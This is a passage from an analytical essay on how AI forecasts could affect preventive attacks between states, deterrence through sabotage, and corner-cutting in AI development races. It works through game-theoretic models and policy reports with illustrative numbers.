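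Most pairs of states probably resemble the calm case, since few governments expect a rival to overtake them suddenly. If rivals kept rising as before, good forecasts would then cause more preventive attacks than they prevented. But good forecasts might also discourage some rivals from arming. Debs and Monteiro show that a state has good reason not to start arming if it knows its rival would notice in time to respond. A state whose strength comes from economic growth can't easily choose not to grow, so an accurate forecast could give a declining rival a reason to attack without deterring the growth.

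## Would states attack a rival's AI programme if they saw its lead coming?

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, think a state is unlikely to go to war over a rival's AI programme. The state's leaders would have to expect the rival to gain a large and lasting lead, believe that force could prevent it, and think they could avoid a much bigger war. Better forecasts could strengthen or weaken each of these beliefs, and might show that AI will shift the balance of power less than leaders fear.

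Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States. That war had other causes, so the bombing doesn't show that a state would start a war over AI. But the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* warns that the idea of striking data centres to stop a rival's AGI is taking hold in capitals around the world, and calls the idea irresponsible.

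### What an attack would need

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which AGI could tempt states into war. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings.

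Clark's AI newsletter, *Import AI 430*, quotes a framework with four variables: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

An example shows how these combine. Suppose A fears that B's AI programme will give B a lasting lead. On the scale used earlier, where a disputed prize is worth 1, the lead would reduce A's payoff by 0.4. A raid on the programme would reduce it by 0.1, and a major war that grew out of the raid would reduce it by another 5. If the lead is coming with probability f, the raid would stop it with probability s, and the raid would cause a major war with probability e, then A attacks when

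0.4 × f × s > 0.1 + 5e

| Chance that the raid leads to a major war | A attacks if the chance of a lead is above (raid works 80% of the time) | A attacks if the chance of a lead is above (raid works 40% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31% | 63% |
| 1% | 47% | 94% |
| 2% | 63% | No attack |
| 4% | 94% | No attack |
| 5% | No attack | No attack |

A attacks if it puts the chance that B gains a lead at 60 per cent, the raid's chance of success at 80 per cent and the risk of a major war at 1 per cent. It would not attack if a forecast led it either to lower its estimate of the chance of a lead to 40 per cent or to raise its estimate of the risk of a major war to 2 per cent. Halving the harm that B's lead would do to A has the same effect as halving the raid's chance of success.

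### How large the lead would be, and how long it would last

According to the RAND analysis that Clark quotes, the danger of an attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think these will come quickly and last. Even an accurate forecast would make an attack more likely if it confirmed those expectations.

An accurate forecast could also show that the lead would matter less than leaders feared. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI would face many of the same battlefield difficulties that already make decisive victories rare in wars between great powers. If policymakers agreed, preventive conflict over AGI should be unlikely. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) adds that AGI would not automatically bring power, because the state that had it would need to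 find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and might sometimes fail. An AI adviser that predicted the technology well but ignored these obstacles would exaggerate the threat.

The length of the lead matters as much as its size. If B's lead would reduce A's payoff by 0.05 a year, a one-year lead would harm A less than the raid itself, while an eight-year lead would reduce A's payoff by the full 0.4. A RAND framework is meant to distinguish temporary leads from self-reinforcing ones, because a state that confuses them could overreact to a passing lead or miss a lasting one. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, describes the first mover's advantage in using AI to attack and defend software as significant but perishable.

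A state that could copy its rival's technology would expect its rival's lead to be shorter. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. Such espionage could reduce the incentive to attack, although a rival that feared theft would probably hide its work more carefully.

But leaders could also underestimate a lead. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made progress that would once have taken a century. Submarines deter a nuclear attack because they are hard to find, and the United States is planning new ones to serve for decades. A forecast based on the past speed of military research would miss the danger that better sensing could make them easier to find.

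### Whether an attack would work

A state can't easily destroy an industry spread across a continent. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attack might also only delay the programme, since copies of the models and researchers' knowledge could survive. Better intelligence could reveal that a programme depends on a few vulnerable sites, which would make an attack more tempting, or that it has no such weakness.

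The target can influence this calculation without knowing what its rival believes. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy is inspired by the steps that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and aims neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it. In the example, if resilience cut the raid's chance of success from 80 to 40 per cent, A would need to be 94 per cent sure of B's lead before it attacked, up from 47 per cent.

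Mueller describes some drawbacks of resilience in an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. The defender pays most of the costs in advance, and may slow its own AI progress by duplicating facilities and tightening security. Partial protection may also achieve little, because an attacker can target the weak points that remain.

### Whether the conflict would stay limited

Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest conflicts to deter, because everyone can see how much harm they would do. Small or hidden attacks are harder to deter. If a covert attack would bring state A a gain of 0.2 and retaliation by state B would bring it a loss of 0.5, the threat of retaliation deters A only if A thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that B will identify it and respond. Better tools for tracing attacks would therefore make peace more likely, and Mueller sees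 no drawback to them.

Forecasting escalation would be much harder. In the table above, the difference between a 1 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of major war can decide whether A attacks. By the statistical standards used earlier, it would take roughly 1,000 comparable attacks to tell those risks apart, so nobody could check a precise figure from an AI adviser.

A leader who thinks war with the rival is inevitable has less reason to worry about causing one. A mistaken forecast of war could therefore help bring it about, and a forecast that war was unlikely could remove one motive for attack.

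### Before and after one side has AGI

CNAS divides the competition between the United States and China into four phases. The other columns of this table apply the theory of preventive attack to each phase.

| Phase | Who might attack, and why | What a forecast would need to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Both states are pursuing AGI | Either, to prevent a future lead | Whether either side will gain a lead |
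| One state is about to get AGI | The other, before it is too late | How close the rival is |
| Only one state has AGI | The leader, to keep its monopoly, or the follower, to end it | How soon the follower would catch up |
| Both states have AGI | Either, if it expects the other to pull ahead | Whether a new gap will open |

The theory offers some reasons why a state might be more likely to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival's. A state that already had AGI would know much more about what the technology could do than a state trying to stop a rival, which would have to rely on a forecast. AGI might also give its owner better means of attack. But a state that felt secure in its lead might see no need to use them.

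CNAS acknowledges that the phases might blur together if AGI arrived gradually or in secret. Two rivals could then disagree about which phase they were in. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, says that if China made a surprise breakthrough, the United States should consider extreme actions, including military strikes on Chinese data centres before China had AGI. He also recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. The exercise could prevent a hasty decision, but it would give Chinese leaders more reason to expect an attack if they learned of it.

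### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the bargaining theory, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, the state would have to destroy nearly all the rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build an almost perfect defence.

A state launching a disarming strike would have to find its rival's submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden weapons, and destroy them almost simultaneously. The rival could add decoys and move its forces at random. Thousands of steps would have to succeed in an operation that no state could test as a whole beforehand. If a strike required 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them would succeed is about 37 per cent.

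Fearon considers a perfect defence even less likely, because a rival could overwhelm it or deliver weapons without missiles. Russia, for example, has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

Economic and military superiority matters less as long as both sides can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of catastrophe. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. AGI would not change this, so Fearon thinks the prospect of a rival getting it first doesn't justify an attack.

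If this argument is right, A has less reason to attack, because it should expect less harm from B's lead and could suffer more by attacking. B's lead could still cause A smaller losses. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or less important territory from one that has them. China might, for instance, use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

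The undersea sensing example from Pruet and colleagues challenges Fearon's view, since submarines would be less secure if a rival could find them. Fearon expects states to respond with new hiding places and other countermeasures. But he concedes that this could bring a costly arms race, and that during an intense crisis each side might fear the other would strike first. His argument therefore gives more reason to doubt a permanent loss of nuclear deterrence than to doubt a dangerous period while one side catches up.

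He also doubts that anyone could tell whether AGI had made military forecasts better or more misleading, because nobody could test them on real cases.

### What leaders believe

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than its real effects. Even if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, a leader who thinks deterrence is about to fail may attack. Mueller gives Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 as an example of how desperation can make a disastrous war look better than peace.

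Beliefs about AI already differ widely. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. According to Mueller, AI companies have strong incentives to encourage high expectations to attract investment, and governments have much less influence over what people believe. An AI adviser that learned from the companies' public claims could repeat any exaggeration to leaders as if it were an independent forecast.

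Clark sees a dilemma in the RAND research, because teaching policymakers how powerful AI might become could make an attack more likely, but keeping them ignorant also seems unwise. Mueller advises a country that leads the race not to oversell AGI's military potential. The country could follow that advice by giving a sober forecast, without hiding anything, but only if AGI really would have modest effects.

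*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise that tested how people might respond to claims about a rival's programme. Participants discussed what to recommend to the US president, guided by someone playing the national security adviser. They first received intelligence that China had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company wanted government support after passing a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI.

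In both cases, participants had to judge whether the technical claims were true. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first favoured more aggressive responses, some of which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. Participants' views of this advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that might make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried most about AI safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

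Two Moonshots is part of a larger series of two-hour exercises. RAND's Girven reports 52 runs of nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a run. Players don't face the consequences of a real decision, and their beliefs may have reflected how hawkish they already were. A stronger test would randomly give some groups a forecast of a lasting lead and others a forecast of a temporary one, then compare their recommendations.

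### Threatening sabotage to keep the peace

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that the threat of an attack could itself prevent a dangerous race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. In a passage quoted by Mazarr, they predict that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects" rather than wait for a rival to turn superintelligence against them. If every state knows that a bid for dominance will provoke sabotage, none should make one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their proposals to keep it stable include clear rules for escalation, data centres far from cities, and more transparency about what happens inside them.

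For this to work, a state must be able to detect its rival's bid for dominance in time, and the rival must know this. Suppose B would gain 0.4 from a successful bid and lose 0.3 if A sabotaged it. B makes the bid unless A would detect and stop it more than 57 per cent of the time. Better monitoring by A could therefore deter B without any attack, as in the earlier example of a state that could see its rival arming.

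Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because progress has no obvious threshold at which to attack. The targeted state might also reach superintelligence before it is attacked and use it to block the attack. Mazarr thinks the two sides would watch each other with near-paranoia, and that either might strike because of a misunderstanding.

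Even rare mistakes add up when two states watch each other constantly. If each state has a 2 per cent chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other is about to win the AI race, and these errors are independent, there is a 91 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in five years. Cutting the monthly rate to 0.1 per cent would reduce that chance to 11 per cent. A false alarm need not lead to an attack if leaders pause to check it, but fear of acting too late would discourage them from doing so.

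Defenders of the proposal could reply that sabotage doesn't have to destroy a whole industry. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a range of actions, from covert interference to physical damage, and a limited act might slow a project without starting a war. That weakens Mazarr's point about hundreds of targets. But limited sabotage would do less damage, so a determined rival might accept the loss and carry on. States would also be more willing to order sabotage on weak evidence if it seemed safe.

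According to an essay published by the Lowy Institute, deterrence of this kind would break down because the advantage of getting AGI first is so large that rivals would race for it rather than remain in a stalemate. Each side would then have an incentive to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other could.

Deterring a rival through sabotage also conflicts with making AI programmes resilient. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal requires each side's programme to be vulnerable, while Frelinger and Mueller want to make an attack less likely to succeed. Mazarr, who also favours resilience, points out that nuclear peace depended on neither superpower being able to disarm the other. Mazarr's alternative combines resilience with promises not to attack, better intelligence about rivals, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind.

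Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would force a rival to choose between attack and defeat. In the earlier example, too, a shift in power caused war when it came all at once but not when it came in three steps. This would be less reassuring if AI research sped up so much that many small steps took only a few months.

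### Does China expect to lose everything?

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, tests the case for sabotage one premise at a time, starting with the premise that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence. The available evidence gives that premise limited support. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds little public evidence that the Chinese state sees an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat requiring extreme measures. It reports that Chinese policymakers care far more about spreading AI through the economy. CNAS reported in August 2026 that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but was not the central goal it is in Silicon Valley.

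If China's leaders hold this view, they may prefer to let the United States lead and then copy its advances, a possibility Mueller also raises. An attack would interrupt the research they hoped to learn from. But their public statements may not reveal their private fears, and a convincing forecast of a lasting American lead could change their minds.

Delaney also wrote the essay described earlier that applies Fearon's argument to AI and cautiously favours transparency. But Delaney considers the commitment problem more serious than private information, which is the problem transparency mainly addresses. A state that developed superintelligence alone might become so powerful that nobody could make it keep earlier promises. Its rivals could therefore have a reason to attack even if they knew exactly how its programme was going. They would need assurance about how the winner would behave, which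 a forecast of technical progress can't provide.

### What a state could see today

Some parts of a rival's AI programme are much easier to observe than others.

| What A can observe | What it reveals about B | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power supplies | The physical size of the programme | What the computers are doing |
| Supplies of advanced chips | How much computing is possible | How efficiently B's software uses the chips |
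| Models that B has released | Some current abilities | Stronger models that B keeps private |
| Reports from spies | Plans and internal results | Work that the spies can't reach |

Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that hardware can do only a limited number of calculations per second, and that the most advanced chips can be tracked while their supply chain remains concentrated. A could therefore estimate an upper limit on B's computing. But Brundage doubts that outside signals alone can show whether B is using it for civilian or military purposes. If B's researchers also found a method four times as efficient, the same chips could do the work of four times as many, and satellite images would show no change.

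Testing B's public models has limits as well. Pruet and colleagues explain that a model may fail at a task when it reasons briefly but succeed when it has much more computing power. A rival that tested it with little computing power could therefore underestimate it. CNAS recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems, since tracking only one is not enough.

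### How much warning would there be?

AI that helped with AI research could shorten the time between the first sign of a lead and the lead itself. Suppose that when A first notices the danger, B is 24 months of work, at today's pace, from a decisive lead, and A needs six months to check the evidence and decide what to do.

| Speed of B's research | Time until B gains the lead | Time left when A has decided |
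|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 24 months | 18 months |
| Three times faster than today (3×) | 8 months | 2 months |
| Ten times faster than today (10×) | 2.4 months | None |

The warning would be harder to interpret if research kept accelerating. Suppose B has 24 months of work to do at today's pace, but its speed doubles each time it completes a quarter of the work. The four parts take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, so B finishes in just over 11 months. After the first six months, a forecaster who assumed a constant pace would expect another 18 months, when only about five remained.

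Real research might not accelerate this smoothly, because large experiments still need chips, electricity and time. These bottlenecks could give A more warning, especially if it could see B building new data centres. They would give less warning if B's main advance was in software.

A very short warning could lead A to attack early, on weak evidence, because it expected no second chance. Or A might decide that force would probably come too late, and spend its resources on resilience or on catching up. In the example, A's choice depends on whether a faster programme raises the chance of a lead more than it lowers the raid's chance of success.

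Predicting the acceleration would give A more time than detecting it only after it had begun. But according to Alexander's account, described earlier, forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. A government that relied on similar forecasts could think it had years to decide when it had only months.

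## Do competitors cut more corners when they know how close the race is?

In formal models, knowing how close the race is leads competitors to cut more corners if a small lead is likely to decide it. Knowing that a rival is far behind can have the opposite effect, because neither side then gains much by rushing. But a rival that is behind and still has a chance may take the biggest risks. The harm in these models is an accident caused by haste, such as the release of an unsafe AI system, not an attack.

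Most of the models include some form of safety-performance trade-off, a choice between effort to make a technology safer and effort to make it arrive sooner or work better.

### A race that the best team always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster that hurts everyone, so a winner that chose 0.8 has a 20 per cent chance of causing one.

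A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival succeeds. With enmity of 0.9, a rival's success is worth only 0.1, barely better than a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 0.9 and the maximum capability is 1.44. If neither team knows either team's capability, both choose a safety level of 0.8. If each knows only its own, it chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by 1.9. A stronger team takes more care than a weaker one, because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to ruin its victory. A weak team with a capability of 0.38 chooses a safety level of 0.2.

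If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead. It takes full precautions if it is at least 0.9 ahead, chooses 0.5 if it is 0.45 ahead, and takes no precautions at all in a dead heat. The formulas from the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.9, maximum capability 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
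| Two teams, enmity 0.9, maximum capability 2.5 | 0% | 19% | 32% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.9, maximum capability 1.44 | 68% | 74% | 73% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. Armstrong and colleagues therefore describe knowledge of capabilities as an information hazard, meaning true information that does harm by spreading. Whether public information (knowing every team's capability) is more dangerous than private information (knowing only one's own) depends on the setting. In the second row, public information is more dangerous because two closely matched teams are enough to produce a reckless winner. With private information, both teams would have to be weak, which happens less often.

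The result depends heavily on the assumption that the best performer always wins, though research is rarely so predictable. Under that assumption, when two teams are tied, even the smallest cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning from one half to certainty, so each team undercuts the other until neither takes any precautions.

### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this set-up but let the weaker performer win sometimes. Performance is still capability minus safety. A logistic function then turns a state's lead in performance into its chance of winning:

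chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−m × lead</sup>)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. When m is zero, each state is equally likely to win. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the one in *Racing to the Precipice*. If two states are tied and one gives up 0.2 of safety, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 55 per cent when decisiveness is 1, and to about 88 per cent when it is 10.

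Suppose both states start with full safety and enmity is 0.9. Each then expects 0.55, which is half of 1 plus half of 0.1. Giving up 0.2 of safety would lower a state's expected result to 0.48 when decisiveness is 1, so it doesn't cut corners. When decisiveness is 10, the same cut would raise its result to 0.72. But its rival has the same incentive, and in a tie that both can see, each ends up with a safety level of

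2 / (enmity × decisiveness)

or 1 if this is larger. At a decisiveness of 10, that is only 0.22. The chance of disaster is 78 per cent, and each state expects 0.12 instead of the 0.55 that both could have had.

### Seeing a rival's capability

Public information can show that the race is close, which makes both states cut corners, or that the gap is wide, which gives the leader less reason to do so. The table shows the model's solutions for an enmity of 0.9.

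| Gap in capability | Chance of disaster at decisiveness 5 | Chance of disaster at decisiveness 10 | Chance of disaster if the best performer always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 78% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 53% | 44% |
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |

Averaged over all possible gaps, public information comes out safer than private information in the paper unless decisiveness is high. With enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, the ranking switches at a decisiveness of 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that closely matched states restore their precautions quickly as luck becomes more important. With private information, a state doesn't learn that it is far ahead or hopelessly behind, so it changes its behaviour more slowly. Their formulas give these average risks:

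| Decisiveness | States know no capabilities | Each state knows its own | States know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| 5 | 1% | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 11% | 47% | 52% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 49% | 49% |

However, the formula behind the private-information figures lets a rival's choice of safety depend on how lucky it will be, which it can't know when it chooses. Solving the model without this shortcut gives a risk of about 30 per cent with private information at a decisiveness of 5, compared with 39 per cent with public information. This weakens the claim that openness is safer in less decisive races. The findings that a close, decisive race is dangerous and that a wide gap is relatively safe don't depend on the shortcut.

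The model also initially assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's, each state has less reason to be careful, because its own precautions protect it less. With no information and unlimited decisiveness, this raises the risk of disaster from 20 to 56 per cent. AI may be closer to this case, since a developer that comes second can still release a dangerous system.

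Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with historical cases. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, which showed the United States that it was narrowly behind. President Eisenhower, who had given speed a low priority, then pushed the delayed American project forward. A test failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, and rivals that didn't know how advanced it was did not race to match it. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen as illustrations. A state that speeds up may also be spending more instead of taking less care.

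### Overestimating a rival

If two states each overestimate the other, accurate information can make both more careful. Suppose decisiveness is 2, enmity is 0.9 and the states are tied. If both know they are tied, they take full precautions. If each wrongly thinks it is 0.5 behind, each lowers its safety to about 0.85, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 15 per cent.

The atomic bomb posed a similar problem, at least for the United States. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this was very unlikely, but some physicists remained worried until the first test in 1945. The United States pressed on partly because it feared Germany would get the bomb first. Germany never built one, and Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known Germany would fail.

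Better intelligence about Germany might not have slowed the Manhattan Project, which had its own momentum by the time it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's account that the project continued to take unnecessary risks even after that.

The project also shows how a race can become more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. This made the reward for extra effort more predictable, and spending reached 0.4 per cent of American GDP by 1944.

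### A laggard that still has a chance

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each side makes one choice and can't improve its capability. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead models two states that learn over time. In each period, both see how much the other knows, then decide whether to wait or deploy the technology. A state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, or a weaker one that it understands better. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is completely safe.

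Here a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A state that is behind can win quickly only by deploying a system it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so it takes less risk. A gap is therefore more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the poorly understood system has a good chance of working. If enmity is moderate, or the system would probably fail, the trailing state waits, and the gap is safer than a tie.

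A leader that learns from a forecast that its rival is behind also needs to know whether the rival has given up or is preparing to take big risks to catch up. Stafford and colleagues suggest that outsiders might reduce the danger by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader extend its lead, though they think reducing enmity may work better. Greater openness could also give a laggard that had no chance just enough capability to be dangerous.

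Safety research can also backfire. In an example with low enmity, two states avoid the most powerful version of the technology available to them when each attempt to use it carries more than about a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If researchers cut that chance to less than about 17 per cent, both states always use it, and the overall danger can rise.

An experiment with human players supports the concern about laggards. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Players took more risks when they fell behind. This result may not apply to real AI races, because losing a game is a much smaller setback and a company or government has advisers and rules that a lone player lacks.

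### When to hide a breakthrough

The models so far treat what rivals know as given, but a leader can often choose whether to reveal its progress. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) study firms that can develop a product with an old method or look for a faster one.

Suppose that, on average, the old method takes four years, while the new one takes two years to discover and one more to carry out. Both firms start by looking for the new method. If A finds it and keeps it secret, B keeps looking and has about a 17 per cent chance of finishing first. If B learns of A's discovery, it does better to switch to the old method at once, which raises its chance to 20 per cent. Disclosure therefore lowers A's chance of winning by about three percentage points.

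A may still disclose the discovery if it can patent the method and charge B for using it. Kim and Poggi find that firms hide their discoveries when the prize is very large and patents offer weak protection against a rival that made the same discovery independently. Firms patent and license their discoveries when protection is stronger or the prize is more moderate. A state can't expect an enemy to pay for a licence, so it has more reason to keep a military breakthrough secret.

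A leader might still announce its progress to discourage others. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 as possible examples. But a demonstration also proves the technology is possible, which can attract more competition. The tactic is most likely to work when the lead is too large for a rival to overcome by cutting corners.

Secrecy can also lead a careful developer to act too soon. Suppose A could wait until its system was safe, but thinks B is about to deploy one with a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If A is right and can end the race first with a system that carries a 10 per cent risk, pre-empting B makes everyone safer. But if B was planning to wait, A has needlessly created a 10 per cent risk. A reliable forecast of B's plans would prevent that mistake. Stafford and colleagues include this motive for pre-empting a rival in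 their model, and it helps explain why a leader may take more risk when its rival does.

Openness also helps rivals who are trying to slow down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. In its model, a measured pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. This is consistent with the finding that ignorance is safest in a single race. When firms meet repeatedly, each can hold back on the condition that the other does too, but only if it can see what the other is doing.

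Even a sincere warning may not persuade a rival to slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two AI developers that each have private evidence of danger. If one shares its evidence, the other may think it is exaggerating the risk to hold back a rival. Both may also wait until the risk is too high before acting, because they fear losing their place in the race.

### When knowing a rival's choice would help

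In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) leave out hidden capabilities and ask when two countries would want to race at all. Each country chooses normal or accelerated development. If only one accelerates, it is more likely to reach AGI first, but if either accelerates, both share an expected loss.

Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country that accelerates while its rival does not raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 75 per cent. Its expected gain from accelerating is then 2, before subtracting the shared loss.

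| Choices | Result for each country if the shared cost is 1 | Result for each country if the shared cost is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both develop normally | 6 | 6 |
| Only one accelerates | 7 for it, 3 for the other | 5 for it, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

With a cost of 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and knowing the rival's choice doesn't remove the incentive to accelerate. With a cost of 3, each country prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained. Better information could then keep both from accelerating because they wrongly fear that the other will.

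The report also considers a race with many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any round. When the shared cost is 1 and AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving each round, restraint is stable only if each country gains at least 1 more per round from normal development than from acceleration. If the chance is 10 per cent, an extra 0.11 is enough. A forecast that AGI is close can therefore make restraint harder to sustain, even if it contains no information about which country is ahead.

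Root (2026) reaches a less hopeful conclusion with a later RAND model. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China sabotage each other in a one-off game, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse or the loss of control over AI. Both models suggest that a shared forecast of those dangers could matter more than a forecast of who will win.

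### How decisive is the race to build AI?

Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the Emery-Xu paper, suggests how to think about it. If developers can reach advanced AI by applying known methods with more computing power, the one with the most resources will probably win, and the race is decisive. If success depends on finding a new idea among many possibilities, luck plays a larger part, and cutting corners on safety brings a smaller advantage. Both may matter, with new ideas determining who leads among the developers that have enough computing power to compete.

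How quickly rivals catch up is easier to observe. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in 2020 but didn't publish the model itself. About two years later, Meta released a model designed to replicate it. The gap was shorter for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had similar results on several math and coding tests. Two examples can't establish a trend, and release dates don't show when each company first had the ability in private.

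A race can be decisive even when leads are short. If the first developer to reach some threshold gained a lasting advantage, a lead of a few weeks could be enough to secure it. But if rivals can soon catch up even after that point, coming second does less harm, which has the same effect as lower enmity. In a tie with a decisiveness of 10, lowering enmity from 0.9 to 0.3 raises each side's safety from 0.22 to 0.67 and cuts the chance of disaster from 78 to 33 per cent. A developer deciding how much to rush therefore needs to forecast both who will win and how long the winner's advantage would last.

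Theft can shorten a lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a rival could steal a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or close much of the gap through less ambitious operations. AI might also help developers protect their secrets, so it is unclear whether theft will become easier.

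Automated research could make a short lead much more important. Suppose developer B follows the same path as developer A but is three months behind, and AI makes research four times faster once a developer reaches a certain level. By the time B reaches that level, A has done work that would have taken 12 months at the old pace. The gap in capability is now four times as large, even though B is still three months behind.

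If performance decides the winner, developers that foresee the speed-up have a strong reason to cut corners just before it, while they are still close. Afterwards, the wider gap might lead B to give up, or to gamble as some laggards do. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if racing raises the risk of losing control of AI, a feedback loop in which AI systems build better ones should raise that risk too. A developer far enough ahead to slow down safely might then have to do so while its research was moving faster than ever.

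## What do AI developers know about each other, and how does it affect release dates?

AI developers know a lot about the models their rivals have released, but much less about models in development or their launch dates. Rumours provide some of the missing information, and in September 2026 one led OpenAI to set thousands of AI agents to work on famous mathematics problems. There is less evidence that developers have changed a model's release date because of a rival. But some of their safety policies openly depend on what rivals do, so a mistaken belief about a rival could weaken a developer's precautions.

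### How developers learn about rivals

| Source | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
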